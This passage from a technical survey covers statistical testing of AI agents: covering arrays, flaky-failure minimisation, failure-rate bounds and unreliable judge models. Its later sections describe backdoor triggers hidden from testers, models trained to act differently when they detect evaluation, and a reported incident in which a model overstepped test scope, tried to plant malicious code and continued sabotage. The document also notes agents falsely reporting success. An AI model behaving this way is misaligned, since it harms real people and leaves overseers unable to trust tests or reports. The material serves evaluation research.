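If tests of one or two changes at a time were enough to predict the effect of three, a tester could skip most of the larger combinations. Arif and colleagues tried making this prediction for five fairly small models, four for images and one for text. For each model, they chose three kinds of change, such as brightness, zoom and blur, each with six levels including "none". This gives 216 combinations, 91 with at most two changes and 125 with all three.

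The simplest prediction assumes that the changes act independently. If a model's accuracy is 0.9 with one change, 0.8 with another and 0.7 with a third, its predicted accuracy with all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. Because changes often interact, Arif and colleagues trained a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, on the results of the 91 smaller tests. It predicted average accuracy over large groups of combinations with an error of less than 7%, using 60% to 80% fewer model runs than testing everything. The largest error was 0.109, for the hardest group, in which all three changes were moderate to severe.

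This suggests that pairs of changes largely determine average accuracy, at least for these models. It is much less informative about rare failures. For the questions that had passed the single changes in Wan and Wang's experiment, a prediction of 100% accuracy under the joint changes would have been off by only about half a percentage point, but it would have missed every failure. Arif and colleagues also warn that their method can go wrong when three changes together have an effect that pairs don't reveal, and they suggest running some three-way tests if a tester suspects this.

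### What this means for histories

The closest published work to a sequence test of a language model varies the order of answers in multiple-choice questions. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo six reordered versions of each of 1,467 four-option questions, instead of all 24 possible orders. The six orders came from the same six-row array that covers every three-event order of four refund agent events. For some questions, at least half of the new orders changed the model's answer. But this isn't a test of interaction histories, because the model saw all four options at once, with none of its own replies between them.

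*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) comes closer to testing interaction histories but doesn't use a covering array. It varies whether a failed tool call stays in an agent's context window and where the recovery advice appears. The agent coverage tools described earlier count states, paths or lines of code, and *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) measures how varied an agent's sequences of tool calls are. None of these shows how many events an agent's failures depend on. Ma and colleagues note that testing methods based on altering inputs mainly suit single inputs and have limited use when context and state build up over several turns. Sorokin and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

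For interaction histories, we don't know whether covering arrays find more failures than the same number of random sessions. The experiments on single inputs give a good reason to test combinations, since more than a quarter of the questions that passed under each change alone failed under some pair of changes. They also suggest that a tester who knows which histories have caused earlier agents to fail should start with those. A covering array can then add the combinations those histories miss and provide a definite list of the combinations tested.

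### An experiment on agent histories

An experiment small enough to test every combination of events could show how many events agent failures usually need. It could use eight of the refund agent's ten events, leaving out approvals and refusals because the agent decides on those itself. If the eight events can occur in any combination, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets. The tester keeps the events in a fixed order and ends every session with the same request, which the agent should refuse. A routine order lookup replaces each missing event, so that all the histories have about the same length.

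Running each history 20 times takes 5,120 sessions, and doing this for fifty different requests takes 256,000. That number is realistic, since Sorokin and colleagues ran more than 234,000 tests and Wan and Wang collected 2.6 million responses, although an agent session costs more than a single answer.

For each failure, the tester then looks for the smallest combination of conditions that always causes it. The absence of an event has to count as a condition too, as in the earlier example of an agent that pays wrongly only if the supervisor doesn't write.

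The tester would then plot the number of different triggering combinations against the number of conditions in each. This plot would be the agent's equivalent of the failure counts behind the interaction rule in conventional software. Each combination should count once, however many histories contain it. Counting it once per history would exaggerate the share of simple failures, because a two-condition combination appears in 64 of the 256 histories and a five-condition combination in only 8.

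If nearly all the combinations had one to three conditions, strength 3 would be a reasonable choice for similar tests of that agent. If many had six or more, eight events would be too few to show where the numbers start to fall. Without running new sessions, the tester could also use the recorded results to compare a covering array with random selections of the same size, as Wan and Wang did. A separate experiment could vary the order of events, which gives 326 possible histories for five events that each occur at most once.

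### Finding the smallest trigger when results vary

With dozens of events, running every combination is impossible, so the tester has to start from a session that failed and remove events until only the necessary ones remain. Delta debugging is an automated version of this process. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) explains that the method divides a failing input into parts and tries smaller versions. Whenever a smaller version still fails, the method continues with that one. It stops when removing any single remaining element would make the failure disappear.

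Delta debugging doesn't always find the smallest possible trigger. If two events together can cause a failure, but so can four others, it might end with the four. Researchers have already applied the method to single prompts. *DDOR* (2026), for example, uses it to find the words that make a model refuse a harmless request. Applied to a history, it would go further than the experiments that replaced one reply at a time, because it keeps removing events after the first successful cut.

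In ordinary software, one run is often enough to tell whether a removed event mattered, but with an agent the failure may disappear by chance. Suppose a history has eight events, only two of them matter, and the agent fails half the time when both are present. The tester removes one event at a time and runs each shorter history once. Each of the six irrelevant events then has a 50% chance of looking necessary, so the tester keeps five events on average. The chance of keeping just the two that matter is 1 in 64. Random variation makes failures look more complicated than they are, so a plot based on single runs would be biased against the interaction rule.

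Variation of this size is realistic. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems. When they ran the same tasks again at temperature zero, the same failure occurred in 68% of runs. Replaying the recorded results of earlier steps and letting the system act freely only from a chosen point onward raised this to 81%, but only 52% of the failures recurred in all three attempts. If a failure recurs 81% of the time, removing each of ten irrelevant events in turn and running the test once each time will make about two of them look necessary. Results were steadier in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), where matched repeat runs agreed in 134 of 144 cases.

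Repeating each shorter history helps, but the number of runs grows quickly. If the failure occurs in 20% of runs, running each history fourteen times gives only a 76% chance of correctly removing all six irrelevant events.

The tester can also make the opposite mistake and discard an event that causes most of the failures. Removing such an event might lower the failure rate from 50% to 5%, but ten runs without it would still produce at least one failure 40% of the time, so the tester might conclude that the event doesn't matter. The tester therefore has to compare failure rates. Reliably telling a 20% rate from a 10% rate takes about 200 runs of each history.

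Valle and colleagues use repeated runs and statistical comparisons in this way for an elevator system and two robots controlled by AI models. They first group the failures, because the same input can cause different failures on different runs. They don't claim that their shortened inputs are minimal, and repeating the procedure can produce a different result. But the shortened inputs often triggered failures more reliably than the originals, which would make it easier to check whether a developer had fixed an agent. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) takes a simpler precaution when shortening the examples in a prompt, accepting a cut only if a second check gives the same result.

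Agents add another difficulty because removing one event can change later ones. If the customer never claims a manager's approval, the agent may refuse immediately, and the customer may then ask for an exception that was not in the original session. Replaying recorded steps keeps the session the same up to the change, but not after it. The tester can write the later steps into the history by hand, but the model may behave differently when the history contains replies it didn't generate.

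The number of events needed to cause a failure may sometimes depend on the threshold the tester chooses. Suppose the refund agent's failure rate is 5% after one event, 15% after two, 40% after three and 70% after four. Two events are enough if a failure means a rate above 10%, but four are needed if it means a rate above 50%. The tester should therefore draw the plot for several thresholds and check whether its shape stays the same.

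## What failure rate do passing tests support?

Even when a set of tests covers every small combination of events, one correct response to a history doesn't show that the agent will always handle that history correctly, because it may act differently the next time. If the agent passes every run, a tester still can't estimate a failure rate from that result without knowing how often such histories occur in real use and how many failures the oracle misses.

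### Running each history more than once

Suppose the refund agent pays wrongly on 10% of the runs of one history. The chance that n runs all pass is 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 29. Repeating each of the 14 sessions that cover every three-event order 29 times takes 14 × 29 = 406 runs. If the agent fails on only 1% of runs, each history needs 299 runs to reach the same 5% threshold, or 4,186 in total.

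These numbers are for finding a single failure. If the agent had ten such failures, each in a different one of the 14 histories, 29 runs of each history would reveal all ten only 62% of the time. Finding all ten 95% of the time would take 51 runs of each history.

Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so the 406 sessions would cost about $2,000 to $6,000. Checking whether an update has lowered an agent's pass rate by ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario. In experiments, Bhardwaj reduced the number of runs by 78% by stopping each test as soon as the evidence was strong enough.

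Bhardwaj also suggests a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few runs to decide between pass and fail. For example, 29 passes in 29 runs support a pass rate of at least 90%. If the developer requires 99%, the verdict on that history should be inconclusive.

### Why coverage doesn't give a rate

If all 406 sessions pass, the tester can report that each three-event order ran at least 29 times without a failure. To estimate the agent's failure rate in use, the tester needs sessions drawn at random from the operational profile, which is the frequency of each history in real use.

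If an agent fails in a share p of real sessions, the probability that n random sessions all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. Zero failures in 300 sessions therefore support a bound of about 1%, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 sessions without a failure. Here, 95% confidence means an agent that failed in more than 1% of sessions would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time. If an agent handles 10,000 sessions a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 100 failed sessions a day.

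This formula does not give a valid limit on the real failure rate when applied to the 406 covering sessions. It would put the rate below 3/406, or 0.74%. Suppose, however, that 5% of real customers ask for an exception three times, and the agent always gives in the third time. None of the 14 histories repeats an event, so the agent would pass all 406 sessions but fail with at least 5% of real customers, almost seven times the calculated limit.

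Failures in sessions chosen for coverage don't give a failure rate either. If the agent fails in two of the 14 histories, it won't necessarily fail for 14% of customers, since those two histories may be very rare in practice.

Random sessions, however, can miss rare combinations of events. If a pair of events occurs in one real session out of 500, there is a 55% chance that none of 300 random sessions includes it, while a covering array includes it by design. A tester who wants to find rare combinations and also estimate a failure rate should run both kinds of test and report the results separately.

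One failure among the random sessions raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 sessions. If the developer then fixes the failure, the tester can't drop it from the count and return to the 1% bound, because the fix may have changed how the agent behaves in other sessions. The new version needs its own random sample.

### Sampling real conversations

OpenAI's method of replaying logged conversations comes close to sampling from the operational profile. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares the method's forecasts with the actual rates after release, and most were within a factor of five. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue did about as well overall.

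OpenAI's largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The conversations were representative enough, but differences between the test software and the live system caused most of the error. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

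OpenAI calculated that about 700,000 sampled replies would reveal any kind of misbehavior that nobody had listed in advance and that occurred in at least 0.00286% of replies. This threshold is higher than the 0.00043% given by the 3/n formula because OpenAI required ten occurrences of each kind and allowed for up to ten kinds. OpenAI also assumed that its automated audit would recognize every kind that occurred ten times. The evidence for this was one fairly common behavior that the audit would have caught.

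Even samples this large provide little evidence about extremely rare catastrophic failures. OpenAI gives the example of one that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

### What counts as one trial

The 3/n formula assumes independent trials, but the steps within a session aren't independent. Suppose a misleading note is in the refund agent's memory in 20% of sessions and makes every step in those sessions fail. A tester who runs six sessions of 50 steps has a 26% chance of seeing no failures. Only the sessions are independent, so the tester has made six trials. Counting each step as a trial would give n = 300 and a bound of 1% per step, when the true rate is 20%.

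When steps are only partly dependent, each session counts as more than one trial but fewer than 50. Statisticians can estimate that number from how strongly failures cluster within sessions. A tester who has seen no failures can't measure this clustering, so the safe choice is to count each session as one trial.

Copies of a session share its history in the same way. Li and colleagues calculated margins of error for their edited conversations by resampling whole conversations together with all their altered versions, because treating each version as a separate conversation would have made the results look too precise.

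Even whole sessions may not be independent. If the agent's notes survive from one session to the next, one false note can affect a hundred customers. The independent unit is then the whole series of sessions between two full resets.

Repeated runs of one history also can't replace new histories. Suppose the agent always fails on the histories of 10% of customers and always passes on the rest. If the tester samples ten customers and runs each one's history 30 times, there is a 35% chance that all 300 runs pass. If the tester samples 300 customers and runs each one's history once, that chance is close to zero. Repetition is the right way to check a particular history, but a tester who wants an overall rate on a fixed budget should run each sampled history once.

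### From short sessions to long ones

A bound on the failure rate from short sessions applies only to short sessions. Suppose the refund agent passes 300 random sessions of ten steps each, so the tester reports a failure rate of at most 1%. The failure rate in 300-step sessions depends on how the risk changes as a session continues. The table assumes that exactly 1% of ten-step sessions fail.

| How the risk changes | Failure rate in 300-step sessions |
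|---|---|
| All of it comes in the first ten steps | 1% |
| It is the same at every step | 26% |
| It grows in proportion to the step number | Over 99.9% |

All three patterns fit the short tests equally well, and so does a fourth in which the agent never fails in the first ten steps and always fails at step 200. Experiments on long conversations don't show which pattern to assume, since some models got worse as the conversation grew and others hardly changed.

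The tester can avoid this assumption by sampling sessions at their real lengths, but the sample may then contain few long sessions. If 1% of real sessions have more than 200 steps, a random sample of 300 contains about three of them. If all three pass, the upper bound on the failure rate in long sessions is still 63%. A developer who cares about long sessions has to sample them separately and in much larger numbers.

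### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

Passing tests are more informative if the tester measures how close the agent came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) used this to predict failures across far more queries than they had tested. For each test query, they estimated p, the probability that the model would give the harmful response. They converted p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They then plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores were, fitted a straight line, and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

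A simplified example for the refund agent uses two points instead of ten. Suppose the worst 1 in 100 histories have a failure probability of at least 0.01%, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least 0.1%. Between these points, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the straight line continues, it falls by another quarter each time the histories become ten times rarer. The failure probability would then be at least 0.56% for the worst 1 in 10,000 histories and at least 2.1% for the worst 1 in 100,000.

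When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of their forecasts about harmful chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

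Their forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the tests, and both sets of queries came from the same source. The forecasts are also sensitive to which ten queries score highest. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific text, which researchers can compute directly from the model without sampling. For an agent that reasons at length before it acts, the tester would usually have to estimate p from many repeated runs.

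The method also depends on the agent becoming slightly more likely to fail as a history gets closer to the trigger, which shows up in the highest scores. If the trigger works like a combination lock, every history except the right one has a failure probability of zero, so the scores give no warning.

### Counting the kinds seen only once

Another method, Good–Turing estimation, gives the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure not yet seen. If n random tests reveal f₁ kinds of failure exactly once each, the estimate is f₁/n. The method comes from the problem of counting species, and *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to software testing.

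This is because if a randomly chosen test had come last, it would have shown a new kind only when no other test showed that kind, which is true of f₁ of the n tests.

Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 447 paths through the code exactly once, which gives an estimated chance of 7 in a million that the next input takes a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred once, and the estimate was about 8 in 10 million. No input had crashed the program. A crash would have counted as a new kind of path, so the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one, but only among inputs that this fuzzer can generate.

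For the refund agent, suppose a tester runs 1,000 random sessions and finds 12 kinds of failure, six of them only once. The estimated chance that the next session shows a new kind is 6/1,000, or 0.6%. If the developer fixes all 12 kinds without causing new ones, the remaining failure rate is also roughly 0.6%. If the tester found no failures, the estimate would be zero, which is too optimistic, so the tester should use 3/n instead.

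The tester could also count kinds of behavior, such as sequences of tool calls, rather than kinds of failure. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if no test has failed, the estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next test fails. This limit can be useless for agents, because if every session has a slightly different sequence of calls, all n sessions are unique and the estimate is 100%. If the tester merges sequences until few are unique, a kind that already looks safe may include sequences that fail.

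*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to count states with too few tests as well as those with none. A tester who wants at least 29 runs of every kind of history could use it to estimate what share of real sessions involves kinds of history with fewer than 29 runs.

The estimate can be far off in small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the error is at most 1/n + 2.42·√(ln 80 / n). For 1,000 sessions this bound is 16 percentage points, so it does not rule out a true value much higher than 0.6%. Reducing the bound to one point takes about 257,000 sessions. The typical error is much smaller than the bound, which covers the worst case. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers one question 15 times and three of its answers appear only once each. The estimate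 is 3/15, or 20%, and one more unique answer in place of a repeated one would raise it to 27%.

The tests also have to be random. Many fuzzers choose new inputs based on the results of earlier ones, and *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) reports later work by Böhme and others showing that existing estimates significantly understate the remaining risk for a common type of fuzzer. A tester who searches for failures near earlier ones shouldn't use those sessions for the estimate.

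### Deciding when to stop

Testers usually look at results as they come in. A tester who recalculates an ordinary bound after every session, and stops as soon as it looks good, will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a bound that remains valid no matter when the tester stops.

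The method works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, the tester starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10%. Each session without such a failure multiplies the money by 1.1, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.1. If the true chance is 10% or more, the tester can't expect to gain from these bets, and the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The tester can therefore stop at $20 and conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%. Reaching $20 takes 32 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure, compared with 29 if the tester had fixed the number of sessions in advance. The full method spreads the money over bets of different sizes and starting times, so that a few early failures don't wipe it out.

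Li, Hays and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a model had identified 538 kinds of failure. At first, about 15% of sessions showed a new kind of failure. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of seeing a new kind had fallen below 10%. The researchers also note that the bound counts trivial and disastrous new failures equally.

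### When the judge misses failures

The calculations so far assume that the oracle notices every failure. Few people can read thousands of transcripts, so testers often use another model as the oracle.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested such judges on a simulated refund desk. A script handled 100 cases correctly, and Mohammadi made 300 altered versions of those runs, each with one planted fault, such as skipping the eligibility check. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but also 33% of the correct ones. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, and the judge flagged runs with those faults exactly as often as the correct runs they came from.

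When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught 86% of the faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. It still missed 41 of the 50 runs in which the agent added an invented promise to its reply. A smaller model flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged every correct run. These results come from small models and short sessions, and planted faults may be easier to spot than an agent's own.

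Results for real agents can be much worse. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders in conversations of five to nine customer turns. In one batch, the automatic judge caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers had found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, although the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. It was worst at problems that involved several turns, such as a customer confirming an order that the agent had proposed three turns earlier. A tester looking for failures that depend on history should therefore expect the judge to catch a smaller share of them than it catches overall.

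The judge model was only partly responsible for the missed failures. Its notes described a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the software that decided whether a conversation passed didn't use those notes. The tester therefore has to measure how many failures the final verdict catches, rather than how many appear in the judge's notes.

Judge models also performed poorly in two other studies. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), one model read 660 full transcripts and gave 640 of them the highest possible failure score, so its scores couldn't separate failed runs from successful ones. The test covered only one model and one prompt. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked at agents that report success when the database shows otherwise. For the same amount of human review, simple statistical classifiers found four to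 eight times as many of these cases as the best judge model.

Missed failures raise the 3/n bound. A judge that catches a share s of failures flags sessions at only s times the true failure rate, so if it flags none of n sessions, the bound on the true failure rate is 3/(n·s). The table applies this to the refund agent, with Mohammadi's step-checking judge in the middle two rows.

| Share of failures caught | Bound after 300 sessions without a flag | Sessions needed for a bound of 1% |
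|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 300 |
| 86% (all planted faults) | 1.2% | 350 |
| 18% (invented promises only) | 5.6% | 1,667 |
| 0% | None | No number is enough |

The share of failures the judge catches is also uncertain. Suppose the tester plants 100 failures and the judge catches 90. To keep 95% confidence overall, the tester can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each of two estimates, the share caught and the failure rate. The true share caught could then be as low as 82%, the 3 in the formula becomes 3.7, and 300 sessions without a flag support an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate.

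If the judge flags some conversations, the tester can estimate the true failure rate by correcting the flagged share for the judge's errors. Zhang and colleagues show that if a judge flags 10% of conversations, catches 20% of failures and never raises a false alarm, the true rate is 50%. If it also flags 5% of correct conversations, the estimate falls to 33%. This correction fails when the judge flags nothing, because the estimate is then zero however many failures the judge misses. The tester can still put an upper bound on the failure rate, but only if human labels have shown that the judge catches at least some minimum share of failures.

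The tester can also have people label a random sample of the sessions and use these labels to correct the judge. When Li, Hays and colleagues simulated this with their coding sessions, they needed 896 correct labels instead of 3,045 to reach the 10% target, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943. This is worthwhile if sessions are cheap and expert time is expensive.

For a bound of 1%, reading 300 random sessions by hand may be simpler, since the result doesn't depend on a judge. But people miss failures too. When Zhang and colleagues had two reviewers independently read the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on only 8.

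## What can behavioral tests not establish?

Behavioral tests examine what an agent does, without looking inside the model. However carefully the tester chooses them, some possible agent would pass them all and fail elsewhere. Suppose the refund agent pays wrongly only when six particular events have all occurred. A tester runs every set of the ten events that lacks at least one of those six, which is 1,008 of the 1,024 possible sets. The agent passes every test, but it would fail on all 16 remaining sets. The tester can still truthfully report complete coverage at strength 5, because any five events leave out at least one of the six, so every combination of their values appears in a test where that event is missing.

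How much this matters depends on how likely the tests are to reach the trigger. The six events occur together in 1 of every 64 sets, so 191 randomly chosen sets have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. Two papers from February 2026 examine harder situations, in which the trigger is extremely rare in tests or the agent can recognize that it is being tested.

### Triggers that are rare in tests

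The calculation behind the 3/n bound also gives the number of tests needed to find a rare trigger. If each random test reaches the trigger with probability ε, finding it with probability 1 − η takes about ln(1/η)/ε tests. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a trigger that one test in 1,000 reaches, which takes 2,996 tests to find with 95% probability. A one-in-a-million trigger takes about 3 million tests, which would cost $15 million to $45 million at the $5 to $15 per session that Bhardwaj estimates for a complex agent.

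Such a trigger would do little harm if it were as rare in real use as in testing. Srivastava considers triggers that are much more common in real use, where they occur with probability δ. For example, a self-driving car's test data might include hardly any snow, while its owner drives only in a snowy region.

Suppose the refund agent always pays when a customer cites a false reference number, and customers do this in one test session out of a million but in 5% of real sessions. The tester then has a 90% chance of seeing no failures in 100,000 test sessions. A record with no failures is consistent with both this agent and one that never fails, so any estimate of the real failure rate based on that record will be off by at least 2.5 percentage points for one of the two.

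Srivastava proves a general version of this. Let L be the difference in average harm between sessions with the trigger and sessions without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. For at least one of the two agents, any estimate of the risk from m random tests then has an expected error of at least

(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

In the example, the formula gives 1.1 percentage points. This is conservative, since the argument above gives about twice as much. The proof assumes that the two agents behave identically whenever the trigger is absent. The error is large only because the tests differ from real use. If the tester samples sessions from real use, ε equals δ, and after 300 tests the formula gives at most 0.03 percentage points, whatever the value of δ.

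A tester could also follow up on suspicious responses instead of choosing tests at random. Srivastava describes an agent for which this is useless. A random function assigns each possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the agent misbehaves if the number is below ε. Similar inputs have unrelated numbers, so each new test has the same chance of reaching the trigger, whatever the tester has learned so far. The chance of finding it in m tests is at most mε, and the expected error is at least

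(εL/4) · (1 − mε)

For a one-in-a-million trigger and 100,000 tests, the upper bound is about 1 in 4 million. It is small because a trigger scattered at random over all inputs is, on average, as rare in real use as in tests. The result shows that a clever search can miss the trigger, but not that the agent would then do much harm.

A trigger can be common in real use and still be practically impossible for testers to find. Srivastava builds one from a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input to the agent has two parts, and the agent misbehaves if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Someone with the key can turn any message into a trigger by adding the right second part, so every real session could contain one (δ = 1). A tester without the key has to guess, and if each part is 128 bits long, a random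 guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of success, or about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸.

This result needs stronger assumptions. Cryptographers generally assume that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. The tester must also be unable to compute the function, or they could pick any second part, calculate the matching first part and trigger the failure immediately. Finally, someone has to supply the codes in real use, so the result fits deliberate sabotage much better than a weakness that an agent picks up by accident.

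### Agents that can recognize tests

Tests may also differ from real use in ways unrelated to the task, such as the wording of the agent's instructions. Evaluation awareness is behavior that depends on these differences, and it doesn't have to be deliberate. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes agents that have only come to rely on a regular feature of the tests from agents that use the feature to pursue a different goal elsewhere, but both can look the same during the tests.

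Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that the tester observes only finitely many histories, that the set of possible agents includes some whose behavior can depend on signs of testing, and that two agents in that set behave identically on every tested history but differently on others. Under these assumptions, no test limited to the tested histories can tell these two agents apart.

The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption. Agents that behave identically during testing produce the same data, so no calculation from that data can tell them apart. The agent that fails after six events is an example, even though it doesn't react to signs of testing. The theorem assumes a rich enough set of rival agents but doesn't establish whether training would realistically produce them.

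Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse because an agent that recognizes tests could fail in ordinary sessions, whereas the six-event agent fails only in unusual ones. More tests of the same recognizable kind wouldn't reveal these failures.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the point with simulated agents that cross a 10-by-10 grid containing deadly lava and a bridge. Guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but are present only half the time in real use. One agent always avoids the lava, and another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the risk-taking agent 0.008%. Under the conditions of real use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the risk-taking agent 48.4%.

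To show that a language model can learn such a switch, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, to answer "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced real use. The answers were only labels, so the model produced nothing harmful. After about 1,500 training examples, the model gave the right label for every new request, as long as the instructions used the same wording as in training.

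When the wording changed but the meaning stayed the same, the model gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. Two-thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. Of the 960 outputs with a valid label, 959 were "refuse", whether the instructions described an evaluation or real use. The model had apparently learned to react to particular phrases rather than to the idea of a test. A tester can easily look for this kind of switch by rewording the signs of testing and checking whether the agent's behavior changes.

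The theorem also comes with a more encouraging result, a limit on how much behavior can change between tests and real use. Let V be the largest possible difference in the probability of any kind of action, and let I be the amount of information that the agent's observations contain about which situation it is in, measured in units called nats. Then

V ≤ √(2I)

If the refund agent's only clue to whether it is being tested is a yes/no sign that is right 55% of the time, then I is about 0.005 and V is at most 0.10. Its failure rate in real use could therefore be at most ten percentage points higher than in the tests. Making tests more realistic lowers this limit, but a strong guarantee is demanding. To keep the difference to at most one percentage point, the sign could be right no more than 50.5% of the time.

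### Do the proofs apply to trained agents?

Srivastava states that the bounds concern worst-case agents and don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that good behavior in tests indicates deception or that testing is useless.

Real triggers may also leave traces that Srivastava's constructions avoid. Existing methods for detecting planted triggers look for these traces by checking whether certain inputs produce an unusual cluster of activity inside the model, or how its responses change when the input changes slightly. Srivastava designed the random trigger to leave no such traces. It is therefore useful for proving a limit, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary training produces triggers that are equally hard to find.

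Ordinary training on a small set of examples taught a small model a special rule for tests. Santos-Grueiro cites this result against the expectation that training favors simple behavior over such a rule. The examples rewarded the rule directly, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would develop one without that reward.

Behavioral tests can support much stronger conclusions when combined with assumptions about the agent's structure, such as a limit on how many conditions a failure needs, a limit on how many hidden states the agent has, or a failure rate that rises gradually as a history gets closer to the trigger. But passing the tests doesn't confirm any of these assumptions, because an agent that violates them could pass too. Evidence for them has to come from elsewhere, such as records of earlier failures, restrictions in the agent's software, or measurements inside the model.

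Testers can also learn more from the tests they already run. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe two imaginary customer service agents whose customers all say they are satisfied. One agent asks questions and works out a solution, while the other immediately offers compensation, such as a full refund. The two get identical scores even though their session records differ. Cherep and colleagues suggest varying the difficulty of the complaint and measuring how long each agent engages with the customer. An agent that handles every complaint the same way is probably following a script.

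A similar case occurred in robotics, where a simple controller that ignored its sensors was competitive with learned controllers on standard walking tests. When the sensors became noisy, the learned controllers did much worse, but the simple one kept working.

Such tests can distinguish agents with equal scores, but Santos-Grueiro's theorem still applies to them. If two agents take the same steps in every tested history, no analysis of those steps can tell them apart, so the tester needs new histories. Cherep and colleagues recommend test environments in which the tester can change one detail at a time. For the refund agent, that detail could be a sign of testing, such as obviously invented customer names. The tester could run the same history many times with those names and many times with realistic ones, then compare the failure rates.

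### Evidence from recent models

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization within the UK government, describes a July 2026 incident in which models took unauthorized actions against real people during its cybersecurity tests (AISI, 2026). In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into real software. No real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so this rate doesn't show how often the model would do so in ordinary use.

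*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulations to find out why the model had acted this way. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar behavior.

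Here, the belief that the situation was simulated accompanied harmful actions, although it may have been an excuse for them and not their cause. The usual worry is the opposite, that an agent behaves better when it recognizes a test. Discarding every run in which the model described the situation as simulated in its reasoning would have removed some of the most informative ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence even in such runs.

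Good results can be just as ambiguous. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news report, says that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Either better training or greater awareness of being tested could explain the lower rate of attacks.

AISI separately tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. AISI advises caution about these results because models are increasingly aware of evaluations and the tests covered only some kinds of misbehavior. The 0% result for Opus 4.7 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a model that couldn't recognize tests.

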